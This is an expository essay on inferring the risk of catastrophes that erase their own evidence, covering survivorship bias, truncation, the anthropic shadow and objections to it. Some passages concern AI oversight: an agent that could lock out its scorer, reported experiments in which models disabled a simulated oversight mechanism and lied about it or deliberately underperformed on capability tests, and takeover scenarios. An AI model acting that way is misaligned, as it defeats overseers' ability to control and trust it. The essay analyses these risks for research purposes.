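# Learning from outcomes that may destroy the evaluation process itself

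## How an outcome can remove the evidence about itself

People usually learn how dangerous something is by counting how often it goes wrong. Insurers do this with car crashes and banks with bad loans, and it works because somebody is still there afterwards to count. A few outcomes make later counting impossible. The clearest example is human extinction, and another is an accident after which nobody can supervise a powerful AI system any longer. The question of what people can learn about such outcomes beforehand belongs to statistics, the philosophy of probability and machine learning, and a small example shows most of the difficulty.

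An overseer scores an AI agent at the end of every day. Most of the agent's mistakes only earn it a low score, but one possible action would, if it succeeded, lock the overseer out of the scoring system for good. After 400 days the log holds 400 scores, all from days on which that action did not succeed. This would be true whether the agent had never tried the action or had tried it ten times and failed. Waiting longer will not add a score for the outcome that matters most, because the lockout would prevent the overseer from recording one.

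The log is still useful, because its length is some evidence of how likely the agent was to succeed. An agent with a one in ten chance of succeeding each day would almost certainly have ended the log within a hundred days. The strength of this evidence depends on how the reader got the log.

### Selection, censoring and truncation

A selection effect occurs when the way cases reach an observer makes the observed cases differ from the full set. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, uses a standard example. Sarah fishes a pond with a net that has six-inch holes and catches only fish longer than six inches. She learns little from her catch about the small fish in the pond. Thomas then supposes that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, and that Sarah knows this. Now the big holes are strong evidence that the pond has no small fish. Sarah could not have caught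 a small fish in either version, so that fact alone does not determine what she should believe about the pond.

Survivorship bias is the mistake of treating the cases that got through a filter as typical of all the cases that went in. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) repeats the textbook example of damaged aircraft, in which engineers can examine damage only on the planes that flew home.

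Some filters remove more evidence than others. *Distorted correlations among censored data* distinguishes censoring, where researchers know something about the cases beyond the limit, from truncation, where they know nothing about them. In an example from *Survival Models for Predictive Maintenance and Remaining Useful Life*, a company starts monitoring its electrical transformers in 1980. The data are truncated because they leave out any unit that failed before then. A unit still working when the study ends is censored, since the engineers know that it lasted at least that long.

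Often a human decision determines which outcomes are observed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that a bank never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Similarly, a judge who detains a defendant before trial never learns what that defendant would have done if free. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) defines as a prior decision determining whether an outcome is available. The bank at least keeps the application forms, so it can count how many outcomes are missing. The overseer is worse off in one respect, because the agent under evaluation makes the decision that determines whether a score exists.

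### A thousand firms

Suppose 1,000 firms take the same gamble and 300 of them fail. An analyst wants to know how risky the gamble was and thinks the chance of failure is equally likely to have been 30% or 20%.

The tool for this is Bayes' rule. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. For evidence E and rival hypotheses A and B, the rule is:

Pr(A | E) / Pr(B | E) = [Pr(E | A) / Pr(E | B)] × [Pr(A) / Pr(B)]

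The new odds are the old odds times the ratio of the likelihoods. Evidence that is equally probable under both hypotheses has a ratio of one, so it doesn't change the odds.

If the analyst picks one firm at random from the list of all 1,000 starters, the probability that it survived is 0.7 under the 30% hypothesis and 0.8 under the 20% hypothesis. Finding that it survived therefore changes the even odds to 7 to 8 and lowers the analyst's confidence in the 30% figure from 50% to about 47%. If the analyst instead picks the firm from a directory of companies still in business, it is certain to have survived under either hypothesis, so the analyst's confidence should stay at 50%. The analyst observes a surviving firm in both cases, but the observation is evidence only in the first, because the directory contains no failed firms to pick.

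Given all 1,000 entries and their 300 failures, the evidence favours 30% over 20% by a factor of about 1.7 trillion. Given only the 700 survivors, and no idea how many firms started, the analyst learns next to nothing about the failure rate. It is worse to mistake the 700 for a complete list. It would then seem that 700 firms gambled and none failed, which favours 20% over 30% by a factor of roughly 4 × 10^40. That conclusion is wrong, even though the arithmetic is correct, because the list omits the 300 failures. If the gamble paid well whenever it did not ruin the firm, the surviving gamblers will also be richer than cautious firms, which can make the gamble look wise.

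An analyst who knows that 1,000 firms started can subtract the 700 survivors and find that 300 failed, even without records from the failed firms. Knowing the total turns truncated data into censored data. *Modeling truncated and censored data with the diffusion model in Stan*, a study of statistical models for response times, describes the same difference: only the censored model uses the number of trials that had no response in the time window. The researchers expected the two models to agree, except that the truncated model's estimates would be somewhat less certain. On their data the models disagreed substantially, which the researchers took as a sign that the data broke assumptions both models shared. A correction for missing cases depends on a model of those cases, and that model may be wrong.

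Reweighting is another common correction. If small firms survive the gamble half the time and large firms nine times in ten, the analyst can count each surviving small firm as two and each surviving large firm as about 1.1, and the weighted directory will have the same mix of sizes as the original list. This works only if every kind of case has some chance of being observed. *Robust inverse probability weighted estimators for doubly truncated Cox regression* warns that the observed data alone cannot confirm that condition, and *Using inverse probability of censoring weighting to estimate hypothetical estimands* adds that a larger sample does not help where some participants are certain to go unobserved. The overseer's log fails the condition because a day on which the agent locks the overseer out can never receive a score, so the log has no rows of that kind to reweight.

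### Three situations that look alike

The directory of surviving firms leaves out the failures. Failures can also go missing in two other ways, and the three are similar enough that people apply remedies for one to another, sometimes with bad results.

In the directory case, an analyst outside the process samples only the survivors. With some effort, the analyst could find the failed firms in court records or at least count them. Thomas gives a medical version. David seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and notes that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. He learns almost nothing about the diet from this, since he would have found ten centenarians even if the diet were rather unhealthy. If he had picked ten people at random in their youth and watched all ten reach 100, he would have good evidence for the diet.

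Someone studying a single history from inside it is in a different position. A geologist who asks how often life on Earth has come close to ending has only one planet's record, not a list of 1,000 Earths that includes the dead ones, and exists only because life on that planet survived. Some philosophers and scientists hold that such a person will tend to underestimate the danger, an argument known as the anthropic shadow. Thomas disagrees, though he grants that the geologist's position doesn't exactly match either version of David's study.

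The single history is hard to learn from because nobody can state how it was "drawn". Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, shows why this matters with two boxes, one holding a single marble and the other a hundred. If a person picks a box by a fair coin toss and then takes a marble out of it, seeing the marble gives no evidence about which box it came from, and the odds stay even. If the person instead picks one marble at random from the two boxes pooled together, it came from the fuller box with probability 100/101. Burock's wider claim is that puzzles about observers are ordinary puzzles about unspecified sampling, and would arise just the same for marbles or wolves. Even someone who rejects that claim can accept that the likelihood cannot be calculated until the sampling procedure is specified.

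In the remaining situation, a learning system or a forecaster receives scores for its performance, but the bad outcome stops the scoring. If a training procedure averages only over the days that have scores, an action that ends the scoring doesn't lower that average, even if the designers fully understand the danger. Similarly, a forecast that gives human extinction a very low probability will look good whenever anyone scores it, because people can score it only if they survive.

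The remedies do not transfer well:

- Hunting down the missing failures is right for the directory of firms. For the geologist there may be no missing cases to find, only imagined ones, and whether those belong in the calculation is the very thing in dispute.
- Counting a long survival as evidence of safety is, on Thomas's view, right for the geologist. Applied to the directory it produces the error of 4 × 10^40.
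- A designer can decide in advance that a day without a score counts as minus 1,000 points. That is a legitimate choice about what to reward. A historian who entered minus 1,000 for every catastrophe missing from the record would be making up data.

A perfect estimate of the risk would not fix the scoring rule either, because the rule would still reward a forecaster who knows the true probability for stating a lower one.

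### Dead observers and powerless ones

"The end of the evidence" can mean an event that kills the people who would have observed the outcome, or a quite different one that leaves them alive but unable to evaluate or correct the system.

Medical statisticians have had to distinguish measurements that were missed from those that death made impossible. *Estimating treatment effects in trials with outcome data truncated by death* examines SCORAD, a radiotherapy trial that asked patients about their general health at intervals. At week eight, 122 of the 341 patients in one arm had a health record, 90 had no record for that visit, and death had cut off the data for the other 129. A patient who misses week four can reappear in week eight, and had a state of health in the meantime that somebody could have asked about. A patient who has died has no such value to recover, though a spreadsheet might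 show the same blank cell for both.

What the overseer may infer depends on whether the agent's success would lock the overseer out or kill them. Suppose the agent has either a 1% chance each day of locking the overseer out or no chance at all. Four hundred days without a lockout have a probability of about 1.8% under the first hypothesis and 100% under the second, so the log favours the second by about 56 to one. That ratio holds because the overseer would have survived a lockout and observed it, provided the agent's chances stay the same from day to day and nobody picked out this log because it was long. If success would instead have killed the overseer, some would deny on anthropic grounds that the overseer may count those 400 days in the ordinary way. The scoring problem is the same in both cases, because no score arrives for the day the agent succeeds.

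Catastrophic outcomes from AI could be of either sort. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction from irreversible civilisational collapse and from permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses its influence over the long-term future and any realistic way to regain it, though people might still live in material comfort. It doesn't estimate the probability of any of these. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, gives a rough guess that if misaligned AIs took over, literal extinction would follow about 25% of the time, and the expected death toll would be about half of the people now alive. Its reasoning is that keeping humans alive would require very little from such AIs, so even a slight motive to do so might be enough. One commenter put the chance of even that slight motive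 at no more than 10 to 15%, which would make extinction far more likely. On the post's own figures, most takeovers would leave survivors who knew what had happened but could do nothing about it.

Official definitions lean towards this second kind of loss. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". That wording doesn't require anyone to die. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes a small-scale version in the laboratory, in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so. It also describes experiments in which models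 scored lower than usual on capability tests after learning that high scores would bring restrictions. In such cases the log has no missing rows, but some rows are false, and methods for missing data can't detect that.

Oversight may also fade without any single event. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that many small shifts, as AI replaces human labour and judgement across the economy and government, could add up to an existential catastrophe without a sudden takeover or a single transformative advance. In that scenario, the overseer keeps entering scores, but at some point they stop affecting what the agent does. Because the log continues, a researcher who identified failures by looking for logs that broke off would count this case as a success.

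## The argument that survivors underestimate catastrophic risk

Geologists can estimate how often giant asteroids hit the Earth by counting craters, and how often supervolcanoes erupt by looking for old calderas and layers of ash. According to the anthropic shadow argument, these counts are too low for the deadliest events.

An early version of the argument arose from some people's fear that a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States might destroy the Earth. It might make a small black hole, or a "strangelet", a lump of exotic matter that turns ordinary matter into more of itself. Or it might set off vacuum decay, in which space drops to a lower energy state and the change spreads at the speed of light. A natural reply is that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years and the Earth is still here.

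Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argue in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that life's survival on Earth for nearly four billion years does not seem to rule out frequent cosmic catastrophes. If vacuum decay typically sterilised a region of space every 10,000 years, almost every region would be dead by now, but anyone still alive would live in one of the few that had escaped, on a planet with a long, quiet past. That planet would probably be sterilised soon too.

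*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković, 2007) expressed the idea as a formula and used it to challenge the "rare Earth" hypothesis. Supporters of that hypothesis think Earth had an unusually fortunate amount of catastrophe, enough to clear the way for new species but too little to end life. The paper argues that observers on any planet would find such a history, so finding one is poor evidence about planets in general. The past and the future differ in this respect, because a huge impact could happen tomorrow, but nobody can expect to find traces of one that happened yesterday, since no observers would have survived it.

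### One possible catastrophe

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010), which gave the argument its name, opens with the same model. The model covers one stretch of past time and one kind of event, such as an eruption as large as that of the Sumatran supervolcano Toba about 74,000 years ago. The event happens with probability P. If it does, humanity survives with probability Q; otherwise, humanity is certain to survive. The evidence E is that humans exist today.

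History can reach E by two routes. Either there was no eruption, which has probability 1 − P, or there was one and humanity survived it, which has probability PQ. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the past contains an eruption, given that people are here to ask:

Pr(eruption | E) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

This is never larger than P. The authors divide P by it to get what they call the overconfidence parameter:

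η = P / Pr(eruption | E) = (1 − P + PQ) / Q

Ćirković and colleagues give an example in which the probability of an eruption over a million years is P = 0.5 and the probability that observers survive it is Q = 0.1. Out of 1,000 imaginary planets, 500 have the eruption, and only 50 of those still have observers afterwards. With the 500 planets that had no eruption, that makes 550 planets with observers, and 50 of them, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past. Observers who pooled their records would put the chance of an eruption at about 9%, when it is really 50%. They conclude that the actual probability is 5.5 times "our initial estimate". Thomas disputes this conclusion, arguing that survival is itself evidence of a low rate and cancels the correction.

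The formula for η can also be written as 1 + (1 − P)(1 − Q)/Q. If every eruption is survivable (Q = 1), η is 1 and the record is unbiased. With P still at 0.5, η is 1.5 when half of all humanities would survive an eruption, 50.5 when one in a hundred would, and 500.5 when one in a thousand would. It grows without limit as Q approaches zero, because the share of observers with an eruption in their past also approaches zero while the true probability stays at one half. At Q = 0, none of the 500 planets that had an eruption has any observers left, so every surviving record shows no eruptions, whether P is 1% or 99%. "Anthropic Shadow" concludes that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events of that kind.

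The bias also depends on P and is worst for rare events. As P approaches zero, η approaches 1/Q, so a rare eruption with the same one-in-ten chance of survival has an η of nearly 10. If the eruption were certain, η would be 1, since every surviving planet would have had one.

Vacuum decay is Ćirković and colleagues' main example of an event with Q = 0. In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that colliders were safe because the Earth and Moon had survived about 4.5 billion years of cosmic rays more energetic than anything a laboratory could produce. Ćirković and colleagues agree that a collider adds very little to the number of such collisions that already occur in nature, so it can raise the danger only by a small proportion. But they argue that the survival of the Earth and Moon gives no usable estimate of how large the natural danger was. They find the same mistake in the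 official safety study for the Large Hadron Collider.

### A series of possible disasters

A real planet faces more than one chance of disaster, so the 2010 paper sketches a longer version. There are N occasions on which a disaster could occur. On each, it occurs with probability α, and a disaster that occurs is lethal with probability β. The probability that a planet has exactly k disasters and still has observers at the end is:

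Pr(k, O | α, β) = C(N, k) α^k (1 − α)^(N−k) (1 − β)^k

O means that observers exist, and C(N, k) is the number of ways to place k disasters among N occasions. The first three factors are the ordinary formula for k heads in N tosses of a biased coin. The last factor is the chance that observers survive all k disasters. Summing over k gives (1 − αβ)^N, the fraction of planets with those hazards that still have observers. With four occasions, α at one half and β at 0.9, about 9% of planets still have observers, compared with 100% of planets with no hazards. Planets that have observers therefore tend to have milder hazards.

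An observer on one planet has to work the other way, from k back to α and β. The authors start with every pair of values equally probable, which yields a posterior density of:

(1 + k)(1 + N) C(N, k) α^k (1 − α)^(N−k) (1 − β)^k

(The paper prints the first two factors upside down.) If the record contains no disasters, the expression doesn't depend on β, so the observer learns nothing about how deadly a disaster would be. Each disaster the planet has survived makes high values of β less credible. With two disasters in four occasions, the probability that β exceeds one half falls from 50% to 12.5%.

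The most probable value of α in that case is one half, which is the observed frequency. So this version doesn't reproduce the 5.5-fold correction of the single-event model, at least for an observer who starts with no opinion about α. Ćirković and colleagues don't mention this. They treat the model as a first step, to be followed by simulations of many worlds, which they expect to show strongly biased hazards among the survivors.

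### The crater record

If the argument is right, the record of past catastrophes should show a pattern. A moderately bad event could have happened fairly recently without preventing human existence, but a much worse one would need to have happened much earlier, to leave time for life to recover and observers to evolve. On a chart of these events with time running from left to right and severity running upwards, the upper right corner should be empty. This empty region is called the anthropic shadow.

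They offer a possible illustration from the Earth Impact Database, a catalogue of known craters. When they plot crater size against age, the upper right of the chart is almost empty. The one clear outlier is Chicxulub in Mexico, left by the impact that probably killed off the dinosaurs. They point out that nobody could find the trace of a 100-kilometre asteroid that struck within the last million years, whether or not such asteroids were common.

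Very few craters support the pattern. *Erosion has erased most of Earth's impact craters*, in Science News, lists the largest known crater, Vredefort in South Africa, as roughly 160 kilometres across and about two billion years old. Chicxulub is 150 kilometres across and only about 66 million years old. The two largest craters in that account are nearly the same size, and one is geologically recent, so they show little downward trend. Giant impacts are also rare enough that a few million years without one would be unremarkable even on a planet with no observers.

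Readers of the forum LessWrong re-examined the data in *Anthropic shadow or the dark dusk of disaster*. One of them thought that the chart depended heavily on two old craters in its upper left corner, and replotted the catalogue. This took several attempts because the catalogue gives some ages as ranges, and a crater dated to between 1,700 and 2,100 million years ago had been misread as 17,002,100 million years old. The corrected plots showed at most "a faint sign" of a shadow, in the period since Chicxulub. Another reader warned that a logarithmic time axis produces the expected slope even from random impacts. If a big crater forms every two million years on average, the last million years will usually contain none, and a logarithmic axis stretches that short recent gap across a large part of the chart. The 2010 paper uses an ordinary time axis, so it does not have this problem.

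The Moon offers a better check, because the same population of asteroids strikes it and an impact of ordinary size there would not have prevented human evolution. In 2010 Ćirković and colleagues thought that nobody could date a large set of lunar craters. Mazrouei, Ghent and colleagues (2019) have since dated lunar craters wider than 10 kilometres and younger than a billion years. They found that the impact rate rose by a factor of 2.6 about 290 million years ago, and that the Earth's craters show a similar rise. They infer that the Earth has few large craters from between 300 and 650 million years ago because fewer asteroids were arriving, not because erosion removed the evidence. This is mild evidence against a strong anthropic shadow, which should make recent impacts look rarer on the Earth than on the Moon. It isn't decisive, because an impact that leaves a 10-kilometre crater is far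 too small to threaten observers, and the shadow would hide only the largest impacts.

### Which hazards the argument covers

Ćirković and colleagues limit their claim that people underestimate natural risks to hazards that meet three conditions. The hazard could have destroyed humans or their ancestors, its frequency is still quite uncertain, and scientists estimate that frequency mainly from records on Earth.

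The bias matters most for risks estimated from Earth's own past. A passing black hole could destroy the Earth, but the bias hardly affects estimates of that risk, because astronomers base them on what they know about nearby stars, which would be the same whatever had happened on Earth. Exploding stars are an intermediate case, because astronomers can count them in other galaxies. For asteroids, "Anthropic Shadow" concedes that telescope surveys now matter more than craters, though it leaves open a faint possibility that a population of large dark objects has escaped notice. The argument fits supervolcanoes best, because the evidence lies almost entirely in the Earth's crust and the Toba eruption may have cut the human population to around 1,000 people. The argument mostly doesn't apply to human-made dangers, because deep history contains no record of them that could be biased.

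Where the conditions do hold, "Anthropic Shadow" suggests estimating the underlying hazard from its causes as well as its traces, for example from the distribution of volcanic hot spots and not just of old calderas. The paper also stresses that the shadow comes on top of ordinary losses such as erosion, so a geologist who has corrected for every crater that wind and water removed would still need to correct for the shadow.

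### Using the date of the Earth's formation

Tegmark and Bostrom looked for evidence that would be available even if catastrophes were common. For black holes and strangelets, they found it in other planets and stars. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed in the past 4.6 billion years, and the Earth could have survived if another planet had. A collapsing planet might throw out particles that would destroy the Earth too, which weakens this evidence. They therefore also point to planets around other stars, which astronomers have seen crossing in front of their stars intact, and to the many stars more than ten billion years old, which should catch such particles more easily than a planet would.

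None of this works for vacuum decay. The bubble travels at the speed of light, so nobody can see it destroy another region before it reaches them. For this case, the argument relies on a less obvious clue, how late the Earth formed.

They assume that vacuum decay strikes at a constant rate, on average once every τ years, so a region of space survives for a time t with probability e^(−t/τ). Observers can appear only if their region lasts long enough for their planet to form and for them to evolve. If τ is short, few regions last long enough for late planets to produce observers, so nearly all observers should find themselves on planets that formed early. A planet that formed five billion years after the Big Bang has an advantage over one that formed 9.1 billion years after it, as the Earth did. If τ is one billion years, the early planet's region is about 60 times as likely to have lasted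 until the planet formed. If τ is ten billion years, it is only about 1.5 times as likely. The time that observers need to evolve is unknown, but it doesn't affect the comparison because it reduces both planets' chances by the same factor.

Tegmark and Bostrom used an existing estimate of when habitable planets formed to calculate how often observers would see a formation date as late as the Earth's. They ruled out a τ below 2.5 billion years with 95% confidence, below 1.6 billion with 99% and below 1.1 billion with 99.9%. A study of the Brookhaven collider had suggested that natural events would trigger such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as the collider would. Combining this ratio with their limits on τ, they put the annual risk from accelerators at no more than one in a trillion.

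In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, Kent (2005) quickly objected to the first version of the argument. Some hazards, such as asteroids, can destroy a planet only after it has formed. Early and late planets face the same danger from these hazards while their observers evolve, so the formation date is no evidence about the rate. Kent also doubted the factor of 1,000, which shrinks to ten under sufficiently cautious assumptions, and was not reassured by a one in a trillion chance of killing everyone. Kent withdrew the note two days later. The extended paper, dated the same day, thanks Kent among others for spotting loopholes. It needs the formation date mainly for vacuum decay, which would prevent a planet from forming.

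The method assumes that the rate is roughly constant over billions of years, and the planet-formation estimate could shift the result by perhaps 20%. It also treats the Earth as a random draw from all planets with observers, which is a contestable choice of reference class. It covers only disasters that permanently sterilise a planet and have nothing to do with human activity. Within those limits, the correction is modest. Thomas calculates that taking 13.7 billion years without vacuum decay at face value would give a lower limit for τ of 4.5 billion years, compared with Tegmark and Bostrom's 2.5 billion.

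### Using the age of the human species

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, examined how likely natural causes, known or unknown, are to wipe out humanity in a given year. They start from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. If the yearly rate of extinction is a constant μ, the probability of lasting that long is e^(−200,000μ). A rate of one in 100 million makes such survival almost certain. A rate of about one in 14,000 makes it a one-in-a-million event, and they rule out any higher rate. Under a less demanding standard, which rejects rates that make survival less than 10% likely, the limit falls to one in 87,000.

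Older starting points give tighter limits:

| Where the record starts | Length of record | Yearly limit, one in a million standard | Yearly limit, one in ten standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 years | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 87,000 |
| Modern humans, Moroccan fossils | 315,000 years | 1 in 22,800 | 1 in 137,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million years | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 870,000 |

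These limits depend only on the likelihoods, so someone who started out confident enough that the rate was high could still believe it.

An anthropic shadow could arise if species take a very long time to develop science, because any species able to date its own fossils would then find a long past, however great the danger had been. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test this by adding a second random event, "observerhood", when a species becomes able to study its own record. They then recalculate the likelihood of each extinction rate given that observerhood came before extinction.

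In the simplest model, observerhood arrives by chance at a constant rate, as it might if language depended on a single lucky mutation. The original limits stay the same if it tends to arrive quickly, and rise surprisingly little if it tends to arrive slowly. Even when the expected wait is over 20 billion years, the one in a million limit rises from 6.9 to 8.3 chances in 100,000 a year, and the one in ten limit from 1.2 to 1.9 in 100,000.

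Observers in a dangerous world have short histories. Suppose a species typically lasts 1,000 years and typically takes a million years to produce observers. Very few species will last long enough to produce them, and those that do will have taken only about 1,000 years on average. A past of 200,000 years is therefore strong evidence against such a world, even after correcting for survivorship.

That reasoning assumes that observers could have appeared early, an assumption the paper's other models test. In one, observers become more likely to appear as time passes, perhaps because populations grow. In another, several steps must occur in sequence before observers can appear. Both models behave much like the simple one unless the increase is very steep or the steps are very numerous. In the extreme case, observers can't appear until a fixed period has passed. If that period were 195,000 years,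 only the last 5,000 years would count as evidence, and an extinction rate of one in 10,000 a year would easily fit the record.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find the fixed period implausible. At an extinction rate of one in 10,000 a year, a species would have a probability of about one in 485 million of lasting 200,000 years (the paper gives one in 200 million). They argue that anyone who accepts luck on that scale should also accept that a species might have developed science early by luck. The less extreme models have the same problem. To make a 200,000-year past typical at the one in 14,000 rate, the model with a rising chance must put the probability of observerhood within the first 10,000 years below one in a trillion. Archaeology also provides decent evidence against a rigid timetable for culture. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but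 such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. This evidence comes from a single species, however, and bears only indirectly on how early science could have appeared.

"An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" also compares its limit of one in 14,000 a year with records that don't depend on human survival. The highest estimate it cites for mammals is far lower, at 1.8 extinctions per million species-years. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Even a generous count of 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years comes to one every 30 million years. Supervolcanoes are harder to reconcile with the limit. One recent estimate has eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres occurring every 17,000 years, which is close to the limit, so the limit is safe only if most of them are survivable.

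Communities in South Africa thrived before and after the Toba eruption, and most species of great ape show no sign of a population crash at the time. The paper takes this as evidence against the idea that humanity survived by luck. The evidence also makes the earlier example of Q = 0.1 look pessimistic for an eruption of Toba's size, and a higher Q means a smaller η.

The limit applies only to dangers that have stayed constant or fallen over human history. Modern travel might make a natural disease deadlier than it was for scattered bands of hunters, and nuclear weapons have no prehistoric record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give the example of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and one in two. If only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk in that year was more than four times their most cautious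 limit for all natural causes combined.

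## The objection that survival is itself evidence

In the single-event model behind the anthropic shadow, an eruption was as likely as not, and it killed everyone nine times in ten. Survivors' records then showed eruptions 5.5 times too rarely. Nobody disputes that arithmetic. Thomas disputes what a survivor should conclude from it, because still being alive after a long time is also information about the hazard. The objection comes to three claims:

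- The long survival of life is evidence that potentially fatal events are rare.
- For someone who takes survival as given, the observed frequency of such events points to a true rate higher than that frequency.
- The two effects cancel, so the whole record points to a true rate close to the observed frequency.

### Jack and the supervolcano

Thomas describes a case called Supervolcano. One person is born in each generation until life on Earth ends. Before each generation there is a chance p of a supervolcanic eruption, and life survives an eruption with probability q. Jack, the nth person, knows q but not p. He checks the rocks and finds k eruptions, all of which life survived, so the observed frequency is f = k/n. Thomas holds that if n is large, Jack should become confident that p is close to f, just as he would if estimating the bias of a coin.

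The proof starts from the probability of everything Jack knows. Any one history with k eruptions and n − k quiet generations has probability p^k (1 − p)^(n−k). There are C(n, k) such histories, and life gets through all k eruptions with probability q^k:

Pr(k eruptions, none fatal | p) = C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) × q^k

The factor q^k may be tiny, but it is the same for every value of p, so it cancels when Jack compares values. This leaves the formula for k heads in n tosses. It is highest at p = f, and the peak gets narrower as the record gets longer.

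Jack could also split this probability into the chance of surviving at all and the chance of finding this record given survival. Each generation avoids a fatal eruption with probability 1 − p + pq, so life lasts n generations with probability (1 − p + pq)^n. Given survival, the probability that any one generation had an eruption is the one from the single-event model:

p0 = pq / (1 − p + pq)

It is lower than p whenever eruptions can kill, and it is the frequency Jack should expect to find in the rocks if somebody tells him p.

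He can also run the formula backwards and look for the value of p that would make his own record most typical of survivors. That means setting p0 equal to f and solving for p:

f(1 − p + pq) = pq

f = p(q + f − fq)

f0 = f / (q + (1 − q)f)

If q is 0.1 and Jack finds an eruption in one of eleven generations, f0 is one half. So if Jack considers only how typical his record is among survivors, he will multiply the observed frequency by 5.5.

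A small example shows why he shouldn't. Suppose Jack thinks p is either one half or one in eleven and finds the two equally plausible. His record covers eleven generations and contains one eruption. Out of a million imaginary planets of each kind, these are the numbers to expect:

| | Planets where p = 1/2 | Planets where p = 1/11 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Life survives eleven generations | 1,393 | about 391,000 |
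| Life survives, with exactly one eruption | 537 | 38,554 |

About 39% of survivors on the dangerous planets have a record like Jack's, compared with about 10% on the milder ones, so among survivors a single eruption favours the higher rate by 3.9 to one. But survival itself favours the lower rate by about 281 to one, and the two together favour the lower rate by 72 to one. A coin that landed heads once in eleven tosses would give exactly the same ratio.

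A longer record strengthens both effects. With ten eruptions in 110 generations, the number of eruptions favours one half by about 840,000 to one, while survival favours one in eleven by about 3 × 10^24 to one.

Thomas describes using only the 3.9 as base-rate neglect, which means ignoring how probable a hypothesis was before the latest evidence. Suppose a doctor is 99.9% sure that a patient has a disease, and the patient then tests negative. Only 1% of people with the disease test negative, while everyone without it does. The result is strong evidence of health, but the doctor should still be about 91% sure that the patient is ill. Similarly, a Jack who knows that he is the nth person, and hasn't yet looked at the rocks, should already be confident that p is very low. Finding some eruptions raises his estimate, but only to about f.

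### What the factor of 5.5 measures

The figure of 5.5 is p divided by p0, the ratio of a known chance of eruption to the frequency of eruptions that survivors should expect to find in their past. If Jack learned from a reliable source that p was one half, he would be right to predict that the rocks contain eruptions in only about one generation in eleven, because people tend to survive histories with few eruptions.

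The shadow argument requires reasoning in the other direction, from the rocks to the chance p. Once Jack has counted the eruptions, he learns nothing more about p from the fact that none was fatal, because the probability of surviving them depends only on their number and deadliness. If he knows only the frequency, he should therefore expect p to be close to it, even though he should expect a frequency below p if he knows p. Thomas grants that this may look contradictory, and also finds the key passage in Ćirković and colleagues hard to interpret. The passage compares an "actual probability" with an "initial estimate" without stating how anyone would have made the estimate.

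In the extreme case, every eruption is fatal and q is zero, so Jack can be sure that there were no eruptions without examining any rocks. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that he should place no confidence in an estimate based on history. Thomas thinks he should be confident that p is close to zero, just as he would be confident that a coin's chance of heads is close to zero after watching it land tails 1,000 times in a row. For both the eruptions and the coin, an estimate of exactly zero would almost certainly be too low, since no chance can be lower than zero. This is a reason for a little caution about short records, whether or not the outcome could have killed the observer. If Jack starts with every value of p equally probable, then after 1,000 generations without an eruption he should estimate p at about one in 1,002.

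### From a coin to a Martian

A defender of the shadow can reply that this mathematics treats Jack as if he were watching Earth from outside, when in fact he would never have been born if any eruption had been fatal. Thomas answers by starting with the case of an ordinary coin and changing one thing at a time until it matches Jack's.

Jacob tosses a coin many times to measure its bias. His dog, Gemma, gets excited by portraits, and each time she sees heads she barks with a known probability of 1 − q. She happens to stay silent throughout, but this doesn't change Jacob's estimate. Silence is more likely when there are fewer heads, but he has already counted the heads. The algebra is exactly the same as in Supervolcano, with heads in place of eruptions and a bark in place of a fatal eruption.

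Suppose Mars has its own sequence of generations and no risk of extinction. Jill, the nth Martian, learns the whole history of Earth and wants to estimate p. Her position differs from Jacob's because the events she studies affect how many people ever exist, while Gemma's barking does not.

This could matter to someone who imagines not knowing who they are. Thomas describes a person undecided between a world of 10 people and a world of 100. Learning "I am Jacob" is ten times as probable in the small world, so it favours that world by ten to one. If a coin toss determines how many people exist, a person can match their confidence in heads to the coin's known chance either before or after learning who they are, but in general not both. Someone who insists on matching it before will reach a different answer for Jill than for Jacob.

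Thomas would do it afterwards, in the ordinary situation where people know who they are, and accept whatever follows for the strange situation where they don't. On this view, it would be odd if people had to work out how coin tosses affect the future population before they could estimate the coin's bias. Thomas expects this step to be controversial, and it is the least secure one in the argument. Other philosophers handle the same problem by choosing a reference class, and some choices give different answers.

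The last change is from Jill, who could have discovered a fatal eruption in Earth's past, to Jack, who could not. Thomas points out that they can otherwise share nearly all their evidence. Both know the value of q, the full history of both planets, and that the nth human and the nth Martian exist. The remaining difference is that Jack knows "I am Jack" and Jill knows "I am Jill". Whatever the value of p, their shared evidence leaves exactly those two possibilities open, and it seems natural to treat them as equally likely. Learning which one is true therefore can't favour one value of p over another, so if Jill should believe that p is close to f, Jack should too.

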